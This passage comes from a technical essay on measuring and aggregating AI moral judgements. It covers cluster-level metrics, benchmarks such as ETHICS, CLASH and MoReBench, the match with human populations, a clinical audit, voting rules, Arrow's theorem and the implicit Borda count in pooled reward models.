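| All items pooled | 16,440 | 0.9093 | 0.9540 |

The pooled F1 score is 0.9093, the unweighted mean of the five clusters is 0.8967, and the worst cluster, commonsense morality, scores 0.7946. Commonsense morality is also the smallest cluster, with 13% of the items, so it has little effect on the pooled score. If its F1 fell to 0.50, an average weighted by cluster size would drop by less than 0.04.

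The unweighted mean counts small clusters as much as large ones, but it depends on how engineers divide the clusters. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence when a system combines perspectives with equal weights. Splitting a cluster can likewise increase its influence on a mean of scores. If Zeng and Mai had divided virtue into two clusters that each scored 0.9738, the mean would have risen to 0.9096 without any change in the model, while the worst score would have stayed at 0.7946.

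F1 scores can't establish that the model understands virtue best and commonsense morality worst. For items labelled 1 or 0, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the 1s that the model found, FP the 0s that it called 1, and FN the 1s that it missed. Correct 0s don't appear in the formula, so the score depends on how common each label is. A model that answers 1 to everything gets an F1 of 0.33 on a cluster where 20% of the labels are 1, and 0.89 on one where 80% are. A score of 0.79 would be well above what that model gets on the first cluster but below what it gets on the second.

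Virtue drops from first place to fourth when the clusters are ranked by average precision, which considers every cut-off between 0 and 1 instead of a single one. Zeng and Mai don't say how they averaged F1 over the two labels, and an average weighted by label frequency could inflate virtue's F1 if most of its items are 0s that the model easily rejects. Average precision isn't comparable across clusters either, because a random ranking scores roughly the cluster's share of 1s.

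Cohen's kappa partly solves the problem. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so guessing scores about 0 in any cluster. Suppose a model agrees with 90% of the labels in two clusters and uses each label as often as the annotators do. Kappa is 0.80 if the cluster is evenly split between two labels, but 0.69 if 80% of its labels are the same, because chance agreement is then 68%.

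Kappa doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between clusters. If people agree with one another on 95% of the items in one cluster and 75% in another, a model that agrees with them 75% of the time in both falls short only in the first. Engineers therefore need to compare the model's score in each cluster with the rate of human agreement there.

A newer test of ETHICS shows how informative the worst score can be. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 100 items from each of its five parts, had three people relabel each item, and measured how often seven models agreed with the majority. The table shows results for four of the models. GaMS is a family of Slovene-centred models based on Google's Gemma.

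| Model | Overall agreement | Worst part | Agreement there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.889 | Justice | 0.820 |
| GaMS 27B | 0.800 | Justice | 0.730 |
| GaMS 12B | 0.799 | Justice | 0.760 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.785 | Utilitarianism | 0.505 |

The last three models look about equally good overall, but on utilitarian items Gemma 12B did no better than random guessing between the two options. With 100 items per part, a score near 0.8 has a margin of error of about eight points. That could explain the difference between the two GaMS models on justice, but not Gemma's low score on utilitarian items.

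Commonsense morality was the weakest cluster for Zeng and Mai's model but not for any of these seven. Virtue, that model's strongest cluster by F1, was the weakest for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Which cluster is weakest evidently depends on the model and the items, so a result for one model doesn't carry over to another.

A comparison of frameworks can also depend on how answers are scored. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts in moral philosophy wrote lists of points that good reasoning should contain. One part of the benchmark covers 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five frameworks. Models from 2025 averaged 65.9% for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for act utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

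The gap between the best and worst frameworks may reflect a bias towards the two best-known theories, but a difference in how strict the human-written lists are could also produce it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 44% of the lists for the benchmark's general dilemmas break its rule that the points should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, twice the gap between the best and worst frameworks. Nobody has shown, however, that the lists for virtue ethics are stricter than those for deontology.

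### Judging from several perspectives

Clusters can also be perspectives that a model has to adopt. For *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected 345 long dilemmas about high-stakes decisions in medicine, business, journalism and government. For each one, they wrote 11 descriptions of a "Character A" with particular values, which makes 3,795 perspectives. The model is asked whether this character would find an action acceptable, and can answer yes, no or ambiguous.

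| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Mistral-123B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.1% | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| Character favours one value but also feels the force of the other | 95.4% | 95.2% | 85.2% |
| Character endorses both values equally | 24.1% | 51.0% | 62.9% |

These results measure whether a model is equally accurate across clusters, where each cluster is a kind of perspective. All three models score about the same overall, but they differ greatly on characters who are torn. The right answer for those characters is "ambiguous", which random guessing among the three options would get right a third of the time. GPT-5 did worse than that because it usually picked a side. In samples of reasoning from two other models, Lee and colleagues found that the models often said the action "might be acceptable" and then answered with a plain yes or no.

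The models also had trouble with characters who had changed their minds. When a character had moved from favouring one value to endorsing both, the models were on average 43 points less accurate about the character's current view than about the previous one. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a test without torn characters would still not detect this weakness.

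Lee and colleagues also measured conditional steerability, which is closer to a measure of equal influence. They place a model's choices between two conflicting values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 might mean always choosing safety and 1 always choosing self-esteem. If the model starts at p₀ and moves to p₁ when the character puts safety first, its steerability towards safety is (p₀ − p₁)/p₀, the share of the distance to 0 that it covered. If it moves to p₂ when the character puts self-esteem first, its steerability towards self-esteem is (p₂ − p₀)/(1 − p₀). A model that starts at 0.30 and moves to 0.06 for safety and 0.65 for self-esteem scores 0.8 and 0.5 respectively.

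Models were somewhat harder to steer towards a value when they already preferred its rival, but the correlation was weak (−0.24 overall) and, among individual model families, statistically significant only for Qwen and Llama. Larger models were easier to steer in total, while smaller ones more often followed one value in a pair much better than the other. A user of a small model may get a faithful answer only when asking for the value the model already follows easily.

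### Equal influence on the verdict

A hypothetical assistant judges 100 cases. It scores each action under three frameworks, positive for right and negative for wrong, and adds up the scores. Specialists in each theory check its judgements and find 90% correct under every framework. But the utilitarian scores are always 0.8 or −0.8, the deontological scores 0.25 or −0.25, and the virtue-ethical scores 0.2 or −0.2.

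| How the frameworks judge | Cases | Framework that the final verdict follows |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60 | All three |
| Utilitarianism disagrees with the other two | 16 | Utilitarianism |
| Deontology disagrees with the other two | 12 | Utilitarianism and virtue ethics |
| Virtue ethics disagrees with the other two | 12 | Utilitarianism and deontology |

The verdict always follows utilitarianism, because the other two scores together never exceed 0.45. Removing either deontology or virtue ethics alone changes no verdicts. If utilitarianism is removed, the verdict follows deontology, which differs from utilitarianism in 28 cases. The assistant is therefore 90% accurate on all three clusters, but utilitarianism has an influence of 28% and the other two have 0%. Normalising the scores would end this dominance without changing the accuracy on any cluster.

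In the 60 easy cases, all three frameworks agree, so removing one can't change the verdict. Including these cases makes the imbalance look milder than it is. In the 40 disputed cases, removing utilitarianism changes 70% of verdicts. Influence is therefore worth measuring only on cases where the clusters disagree.

The removal test can also miss clusters that overlap. If honesty and the right to know always favor the same judgement, removing either one may not change the model's answer, even though the two together determine it. Removing clusters in pairs as well as one at a time would reveal this. For a model trained on pooled data, the test takes a lot of compute because engineers have to retrain the model without one of the datasets.

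If engineers have given the frameworks different credences, they should compare each framework's influence with its intended weight instead of aiming for equal influence. A large gap between the two would mean that the weights don't have their stated effect.

Asking the model for its reasons takes less work than removing clusters, but is less reliable. Machidon and colleagues had people and models choose reasons from a fixed list. In one item, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the deontology items, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the three strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). Two judges can therefore agree on a label but give different reasons. Machidon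 and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, whereas removing a cluster directly tests that cluster's effect.

### Matching a population

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of proportions differ. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0, when the proportions are identical, to 1, when no answer appears in both sets. Dubey and colleagues used the same measure for conflict between frameworks.

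In the dementia example, 60% of the invented population recommended the lie, and 25% and 15% chose the other two answers. A model that always recommends the lie has a divergence of 0.24 from this population, while a model that picks among the three answers at random, with equal chances, has a divergence of 0.06. Random guessing uses no information about the question but matches divided opinion better here than always giving the most common answer, so any study of divided questions needs it as a baseline.

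Divergence can also be small even when a model omits a view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only ten percentage points, but it omits an answer that one person in ten would choose.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind of match on everyday dilemmas. It started with 22,451 posts from the Reddit forum behind *Scruples*. To keep the tested models from recalling old threads, the team had a language model rewrite each story without the forum's style, and kept only the versions that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements.

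Each judgement is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Russo and colleagues asked a model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then took the difference between the percentage of human judgements and the percentage of model judgements that were "acceptable". The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best single models, which were from OpenAI, and 22 points for a "council" that mixed answers from all ten models. Giving the model a typical commenter's age and gender in the prompt did not close the gap.

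The models matched human judgements less closely as human disagreement grew. They came close where at least nine in ten people agreed, but where people split almost evenly, the gap was about 34 points for the OpenAI models. Choosing at random would have come much closer on those dilemmas, because the models usually gave the same judgement each time they were asked.

Russo and colleagues also compared the explanations that people and models gave. They used Kaleido to extract 3,783 expressions of value from these explanations, then reduced them to 60 values using clustering, a language model and five annotators. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, against 5.5% of people's.

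### Dynamic Moral Profiling

To narrow both gaps, Russo and colleagues designed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations, and use the counts to estimate how likely each value is for a given topic, such as family or money.
2. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles as there are human judgements. A profile might be honesty 0.5, care 0.3 and autonomy 0.2.
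3. Give the model one profile at a time and ask it to judge the dilemma by those values.

The profiles contain no information about which verdict people preferred. The baseline for the first two rows of the table is the council of models.

| Measure | Without profiles | With profiles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from human judgements | 22 points | 8 points | – |
| Gap where people disagree most | 31 points | 5 points | – |
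| Share of mentions in the ten commonest values | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
| Entropy of values, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The team report this as a 64.3% improvement in alignment and a 13.1% gain in value diversity. The first two rows measure the match with a population, and the last two measure coverage. If the entropy is relative to all 60 values, people's explanations of a dilemma were as varied as if they had drawn equally on about ten values. On the same assumption, the equivalent number for the models is between six and seven without the profiles and about eight with them.

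A method might match divided opinion better simply because it makes answers more varied, as random guessing does. Russo and colleagues have partial evidence against this explanation, because the profiles they drew from the broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory brought no improvement. Varying the prompt therefore isn't enough by itself. Profiles drawn at random from the same 60 values would be a stricter control.

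The gain in diversity is less impressive because the prompt specifies which values the model should use. Entropy also doesn't measure whether a value is relevant, so a model that named values at random would get the highest possible score.

On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%. Entropy rose only from 0.47 to 0.50, about half the original gain. These figures are a better guide than the original ones to how the method would do on new questions, but they still concern one English-speaking forum, whose users chose to post there.

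Because most users see only one answer, Russo and colleagues also had the model merge several profiles into a single reply. A hundred people rated these replies as clearly more pluralistic than ordinary ones, but preferred them overall only 51.6% of the time.

### Coverage measured against people

Measuring coverage requires a list of the views a response could express. A list generated by GPT-4, like the one behind Kaleido, may omit the same views as the models being tested. Some newer benchmarks build the list from people's opinions instead. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes one, PluralEval, that splits crowd discussions into single opinions, groups similar ones and uses a model to check which groups a response expresses.

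*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses another benchmark, which groups people by their opinions separately for each of 60 questions. A judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a response would represent each person, and the benchmark averages these scores within each group. Suppose a response scores 4.6 with 50 people who share one view and 1.8 with five who share another. The average over people is 4.3, but the average over the two groups is 3.2, because the smaller group counts as much as the larger one. Since the benchmark regroups people for each question, it doesn't show whether the same people are poorly represented every time.

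### A clinical audit in which the measures disagree

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measures the same models under three of the four meanings of balance. Its clusters are the four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and justice. Its test, VALUEPRISM, is separate from the ValuePrism dataset used to train Kaleido.

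Each of the 50 cases has two medically reasonable options that favour different principles. In one, a doctor can hold a psychiatric patient against their will, which favours beneficence and nonmaleficence, or discharge them, which favours autonomy and justice. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once each.

Chandak and colleagues estimated each principle's influence by fitting the equation log(p/(1 − p)) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J. Here, p is how often a model or physician chooses the first option, each Δ is how much more the first option favours a principle than the second does, and each w is the weight that best explains the choices. They then converted the four weights into shares that sum to 1.

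| Meaning of balance | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Weight of each principle in the choices | Significantly unequal for 10 of 12 models |
| Match with a population, case by case | Entropy of repeated decisions | Median of 0 for 11 of 12 models, 0.855 for the physicians |
| Match with a population, overall priorities | Jensen–Shannon divergence from the physicians' combined weights | 8 of 12 models within the physicians' own range |
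| Coverage | Share of the relevant principles that the answer mentioned | 0.86 on average |

An entropy of 0.855 corresponds to an 18 to 7 split among physicians, while a typical model gave the same recommendation all ten times. Models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians more. Yet most models mentioned principles on both sides before deciding, and most had overall priorities that would not be unusual for a physician. A developer could cite the last two rows as evidence of balance, though a critic could use the first two to argue against it.

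Here too, a model that gave each principle equal weight (25%) would not match the physicians, whose combined choices gave autonomy 43.7%. The four models furthest from the physicians, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

The weights are the least certain part of the audit. When other physicians judged which principles each option favoured, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the order of all four principles stayed the same for only two. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was much more stable. The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres.

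Coverage also doesn't measure how much attention each side gets. A version of the measure based on the share of the answer that discusses each principle averaged 0.61, perhaps because models use more words to defend the option they have chosen. A patient who reads such an answer still gets one recommendation, and nearly every other patient with that case would get the same one.

### The least that would support a claim of balance

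To support a claim that a model's verdicts are balanced, a developer needs at least two measures for each value cluster. The first is how often the model agrees with the cluster's own labels, corrected for chance and compared with how often people agree. The second is the share of disputed cases in which removing the cluster changes the verdict, compared with the weight the developer intended the cluster to have.

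Accuracy and influence both need to be measured. The invented assistant that always follows utilitarianism would pass a test of accuracy alone. A model could also give deontology a full say but misjudge what it requires, which a test of influence alone would miss. The developer should publish both figures for every cluster, with the number of items used to calculate each. With 100 disputed cases, an influence of 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between clusters mean little.

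Broader claims need a third measure. If the developer also claims that the model represents a population, they should report the divergence for each group of people on questions that divide the groups, with random guessing as the baseline. If they claim that the model shows users the range of reasonable views, they should report both coverage and validity (the share of an answer's views that people support).

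Chandak and colleagues come closest to this standard, since they estimated how much each value influenced judgements in cases chosen because values conflict. They did not ask the models to judge a case by autonomy alone or by justice alone. A low weight for autonomy could therefore mean that a model gives less priority to the patient's wishes or that it is worse at identifying which option respects them.

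## Which voting rule to use and what the votes are worth

Even if a developer knows how accurate and influential each value cluster is, they still have to choose a rule for aggregating the votes. Different rules can give different verdicts from the same votes.

### Eleven ballots and four winners

In the earlier example, a father keeps asking his daughter when his late wife will be home. Suppose eleven people, real or simulated, rank four things she could do: lie and say her mother is at the shops, change the subject, ask him about her mother, or tell him the truth.

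| People | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lie | Change the subject | Ask about her | Tell the truth |
| 3 | Tell the truth | Ask about her | Change the subject | Lie |
| 2 | Change the subject | Ask about her | Tell the truth | Lie |
| 1 | Lie | Ask about her | Tell the truth | Change the subject |
| 1 | Ask about her | Tell the truth | Change the subject | Lie |

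Four well-known rules give four different winners.

- Plurality counts only first choices. Lying wins with five, against three for the truth, two for changing the subject and one for asking.
- The Borda count gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot. Asking wins with 19 points, ahead of changing the subject (18), lying (15) and the truth (14).
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes its ballots to their next choice, until one option has a majority. Asking goes out first, and its ballot passes to the truth. Changing the subject goes out next, and its two ballots also pass to the truth, which beats lying by six to five.
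- Copeland's rule compares the options two at a time and counts the wins. Changing the subject beats each of the other three by six to five.

Six of the eleven people put the plurality winner last. Only one person puts the Borda winner first, but nobody puts it last. Choosing a rule means deciding how to weigh first-choice support against broad acceptability, which is partly a moral question. All four rules also ignore how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Engineers therefore don't have to put theories on a common scale, a problem that complicates expected choiceworthiness, but a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

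### Arrow's theorem and Proportional Say

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule of this kind can have every property one would want. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* applies the theorem to moral theories, with three conditions:

- Non-dictatorship: no theory chosen in advance always gets its way.
- Pareto efficiency: if every theory prefers action A to action B, the rule doesn't choose B.
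- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule chooses A rather than B, adding another action to the list doesn't make it choose B.

With three or more options, any rule that meets the last two conditions and involves no randomness is a dictatorship, so designers of voting rules usually give up one of those two conditions.

Without independence, a losing option can change the winner, as the eleven ballots show. If nobody had proposed telling the truth, changing the subject would have won the Borda count by 12 points to 11. Adding the truth, which comes last, makes asking win. Under instant runoff, changing the subject would have had an outright majority if nobody had proposed the lie. Copeland's rule avoids this problem on these ballots because one option beats each of the others head to head, but it has the same weakness when majorities form a cycle, as they can in the moral parliament.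 In a cycle of three options, a majority prefers one of the losing options to the winner, and that option would win if the third were removed.

Ecoffet and Lehman also state their idea of proportional influence more exactly, as the principle of Proportional Say. Each theory gets the same budget for buying votes and pays the same prices, and the system multiplies its votes by its credence. In their first version, Nash voting, each theory spends its budget over a series of decisions in whatever way serves it best. This encourages tactical voting. A theory that slightly prefers one action may spend everything on it, so a compromise that is no theory's first choice can't win. A theory also has no reason to spend less when little is at stake for it.

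Ecoffet and Lehman's second version, variance voting, calculates the votes from each theory's scores, which rules out tactical voting. Following Bogosian's advice, it divides the scores by their typical spread across all the situations the agent meets, not their spread in the present case. Takeshita and colleagues found that advice too hard to follow, but for an agent in a simulated world, training supplies the situations. Variance voting proved less resistant to irrelevant alternatives than Nash voting, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting sacrifices Pareto efficiency.

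### A pooled reward model has already voted

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that engineers who merge preference data are using the Borda count, even if they think they have avoided choosing a voting rule.

Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons, across all hidden contexts, in which people prefer response a to response b. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over the possible alternatives b. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model with the usual penalty scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

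If annotators drawn at random from the eleven people compare random pairs of the four answers, they prefer asking about the mother in 19 of every 33 comparisons that include it, and changing the subject in 18 of every 33 that include that answer. The reward model therefore scores asking highest, and further training pushes the assistant towards asking, although a majority would rather it changed the subject.

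The result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any scores, and annotators who see every pair equally often. Real datasets don't meet the last condition. If annotators mostly compared asking with changing the subject, the order of those two could reverse.

The theorem applies to merged datasets as well as mixed groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's preference data, where annotators judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The same applies to a merged set of moral comparisons unless the input names the framework, which is then no longer hidden. Most moral datasets contain labels instead of comparisons, so the implicit rule is closer to plurality. In the earlier white lie example, the pooled model returned the most common label.

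A Borda count can serve a minority badly. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who prefer other information to details of a grant for low-income applicants. Suppose the other information is worth 1 point to each of 80 richer students, and the grant information is worth 20 points to each of 20 poorer ones. The grant information is worth more in total, 400 points to 80, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

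Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If one of the two annotators whose first choice is changing the subject ranked asking last instead of second, asking would drop to 17 points and changing the subject would win.

As a partial remedy, the team trains a reward model to output a range of scores for each response, where a wide range suggests that people or criteria disagree about the response. On the Anthropic data, this model detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels showing which part of the dataset each comparison came from. For moral data, a wide range could mark the cases that need an explicit vote.

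### Juries from three centuries

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes an explicit vote in which a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of small reward models ranks them, and a stated voting rule picks the winner. As a society's values change, developers can add new jurors without retraining the rest of the system.

Each juror is a list of six weights, one for each foundation in a newer version of moral foundations theory: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. An answer has a score from −2 to 2 on each foundation, and the juror's reward is the weighted sum of these scores. For example, an answer might score 2 on authority, −1 on equality and 0 on the rest. A typical sixteenth-century traditionalist in Freedman's test has weights of 1.2 for authority and −1.0 for equality, so the reward is 2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4. A typical twenty-first-century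 progressive has weights of −0.4 for authority and 1.2 for equality, so the reward is −0.8 − 1.2 = −2.0.

The jurors in the test are synthetic. Freedman specified two outlooks for each of three centuries and sampled individuals around them. The sixteenth-century group is 75% traditionalist and 25% reformist, the twentieth-century group is 50% traditionalist and 50% liberal, and the modern group is 70% progressive and 30% conservative. Each simulated person compared pairs of answers, and the system estimated their weights from those choices. The estimates ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs correctly.

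Freedman then drew 200 juries of 30 from each century, and 200 mixed juries with equal numbers from all three. The juries voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The table shows the numbered answer that won most often on gender equality, and the share of the 200 draws in which it won.

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) | 6 (100%) |
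| 20th century | 8 (67%) | 8 (81%) | 8 (97%) | 8 (94%) |
| 21st century | 3 (100%) | 3 (95%) | 3 (55%) | 3 (93%) |
| Mixed | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |

In the mixed jury, the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite usually wins under plurality and instant runoff, while the twentieth-century jurors' favourite wins under Borda and Copeland. Over all three questions, the four rules gave the same winner in seven of nine cases with single-century juries, but in only one of three with mixed juries.

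Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups. Diversity can't be the whole explanation, because the four rules agreed on all three questions for the twentieth-century jury, which was nearly as divided as the mixed one. On gender equality, the average correlation between two jurors' rankings was 0.08 for the twentieth-century jury and 0.04 for the mixed jury. The pattern of disagreement may matter more than the amount. Chance also matters, since the mixed jury's plurality winner lost in 45% of the draws.

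These experiments test voting rules, not historical morality, because Freedman chose the weights. They also don't show whether a reward model could learn the six foundations from text, because every answer came with its foundation scores.

### Near-duplicate answers

Freedman prefers instant runoff because some voting rules work poorly when candidates are near-copies of each other, which voting theorists call clones. A language model asked for ten candidate answers tends to produce clusters of similar ones.

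Suppose the list for the daughter includes three wordings of the lie, and the lie's five supporters split two, two and one. Under plurality, telling the truth now wins with three first-choice votes. Under instant runoff, the five ballots end up with the same wording as the less popular ones are eliminated, so the truth still wins six to five.

Clones affect the Borda count in the opposite way. If we add a second wording of "change the subject" that everyone ranks just below the original, the original gains a point on all eleven ballots, while asking gains one only on the five ballots that rank it above both. Changing the subject then wins by 29 points to 24. A model that happens to write several versions of one answer could therefore decide the vote.

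Instant runoff can eliminate an option that would beat each of the others head to head, as it did with changing the subject. An engineer who already has the rankings can run all four rules with almost no extra work. If the rules all pick the same option, the choice of rule doesn't matter for that case, and if they don't, the system can report this to the user.

### When every theory prefers the same action

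Expected choiceworthiness can violate Pareto efficiency, seemingly the safest of Arrow's conditions, when credences vary from one action to another, as an earlier example showed. *Accounting for Context* proves that the same is true of a broad class of rules.

In the paper's example, a robot must choose between two rooms in a burning hospital. The left-hand room holds scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the right-hand room holds one unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, in which an agent calculates the consequences of each action, the left-hand room scores 1 and the right-hand room scores 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, in which an agent follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't, the scores are 4 and 3. Both theories therefore favor the left-hand room.

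The two theories start with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Because the robot's small computer makes its calculations unreliable, the system multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever the score depends on calculation, then rescales the credences to sum to 1. For the left-hand room, both scores depend on calculation, so the rescaled credences are still 0.6 and 0.4, and the total is 2.2. For the right-hand room, two-level utilitarianism relies on a rule about saving lives, so the system cuts only the other theory's credence. The rescaled credences are about 0.13 and 0.87, and the total is 2.61, so the robot goes right.

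The paper compares this with admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley. Women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The paper concludes that the robot's choice isn't really a problem, and that the paradox shows the limits of rules that ignore context. The comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion. The department rates are the better guide to how departments treated women, and their equivalent here is each theory's own ranking, which favours the left-hand room. An engineer can allow for unreliable calculations without this risk by lowering a theory's credence by the same amount for every action in a case.

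### What people think is a fair compromise

Another way to choose a rule is to ask which compromises people find fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared two rules. The utilitarian sum adds up each option's benefits to all groups, weighted by group size. The Nash product, which they link to contractualism (the idea that a fair arrangement is one everyone could agree to), multiplies the benefits instead, with the group's weight as an exponent:

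- sum: b₁·u₁ + b₂·u₂ + b₃·u₃
- product: u₁^b₁ × u₂^b₂ × u₃^b₃

Suppose one health policy saves three equal groups 101, 101 and 1 minutes of travel, and another saves each group 51. The first policy has the higher sum, 203 to 153. With equal weights, the second has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201, because a very small number for any group shrinks the product.

American participants saw three such policies at a time and picked the best compromise. Where the two rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers without charts matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 matched the product, even when the chart was designed to show the sum. Participants seem to have needed the charts, because when both rules favoured the same policy, those without charts chose it only 42% of the time, and guessing would have given 33%.

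This is good evidence about how Americans would share out benefits among groups, but weaker evidence about moral theories, because a theory can't be deprived of a benefit as a person can. One technical advantage of using the product to combine theories is that multiplying all of one theory's scores by 100 doesn't change the ranking, so engineers don't need to normalise the scale.

However, the product needs a meaningful zero for each framework's scores, and deontology has no agreed zero. In the earlier table, action A scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 under the three frameworks and B scored 0.5 under each, so A has the higher product, 0.144 to 0.125. Subtracting 0.3 from every deontological and virtue-ethical score changes no framework's ranking or gaps, but B then wins by 0.020 to 0.009.

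The choice between sum and product may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to data from Value Kaleidoscope, whose model, Kaleido, adds up its weighted values. The two rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases.

### Why correlated votes add little

No voting rule can extract information that the votes don't contain. In the table, each vote is right 80% of the time and the majority decides. The table compares fully independent votes with votes that share a single source in half of all cases, and in those cases are all right or all wrong together.

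| Number of votes | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, partly shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

When votes partly share a source, eleven are nearly as good as a million. A standard formula gives a rough estimate of the loss. If n equally reliable votes have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Ten samples from one model with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore worth about 1.1 independent votes.

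The same formula gives about 1.3 independent votes for Freedman's 30 sixteenth-century jurors, whose rankings on gender equality had an average correlation of 0.74. The jury is meant to represent its century, so the vote is supposed to reveal this agreement. The correlation is a problem only if someone treats the unanimous result as 30 separate pieces of evidence that the answer is right.

Votes from frameworks are usually meant as evidence of that second kind. When a model condemns an action as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, the user may conclude that the action is clearly wrong from every perspective. But all three votes could come from one bias. If training has left the model strongly attached to personal autonomy, a value that Russo and colleagues found far more often in models' explanations than in people's, it could defend the same verdict as a utilitarian because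 people know their own interests best, as a deontologist because consent is a right, and as a virtue ethicist because a good person is respectful.

### Weighting models by reliability

A voting rule can give more weight to better votes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, using 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit that GPT-4o-mini had shortened. Several older language models, four in the main test, scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 to 1 in each of the five categories of the ETHICS dataset.

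The method assumes that each action is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory, and that each model's scores cluster around one value for acceptable actions and another for unacceptable ones. It starts with a guess at those values and uses them to estimate how likely each action is to be acceptable. It then uses these estimates to recalculate each model's two values and how widely its scores vary around them, and repeats both steps until the numbers stabilize. Models have more influence on the estimates if their scores separate the two kinds of action sharply and consistently.

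To test reliability weighting, the team added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake model agreed with the group's verdict more than any real model did, with F1 scores of 72 to 81 out of 100. With reliability weighting, its scores fell to between 42 and 56, while the real models' scores hardly changed.

Averaging did so badly because the real models mostly gave moderate scores, so a single 0 or 1 could push the average across the midpoint. If each model had cast a plain yes or no, the random voter would have had only one vote in five. The test shows that weighting protects against an erratic voter with extreme scores, though a simple majority would also give some protection.

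The method doesn't protect against a bias that most of the models share. It has no human labels, so it measures reliability by agreement among the models. If three models have the same prejudice and the fourth doesn't, the fourth looks unreliable and loses influence. Yuan and colleagues also retrained part of one outlying model to bring it closer to the consensus, which makes its vote less independent.

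The consensus matched human judgements on 56% of 400 dilemmas for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, where random guessing between the two possible answers would match about 50%. On cases that people found totally moral or totally immoral, the match rose to 68% for deontology and 78% for utilitarianism. In one published case, an uncle gave his nephews a games console, saw them neglect school for it, and traded it for furniture. Two groups of annotators, one Asian and one European, found this acceptable under both theories, but the combined models condemned it under both.

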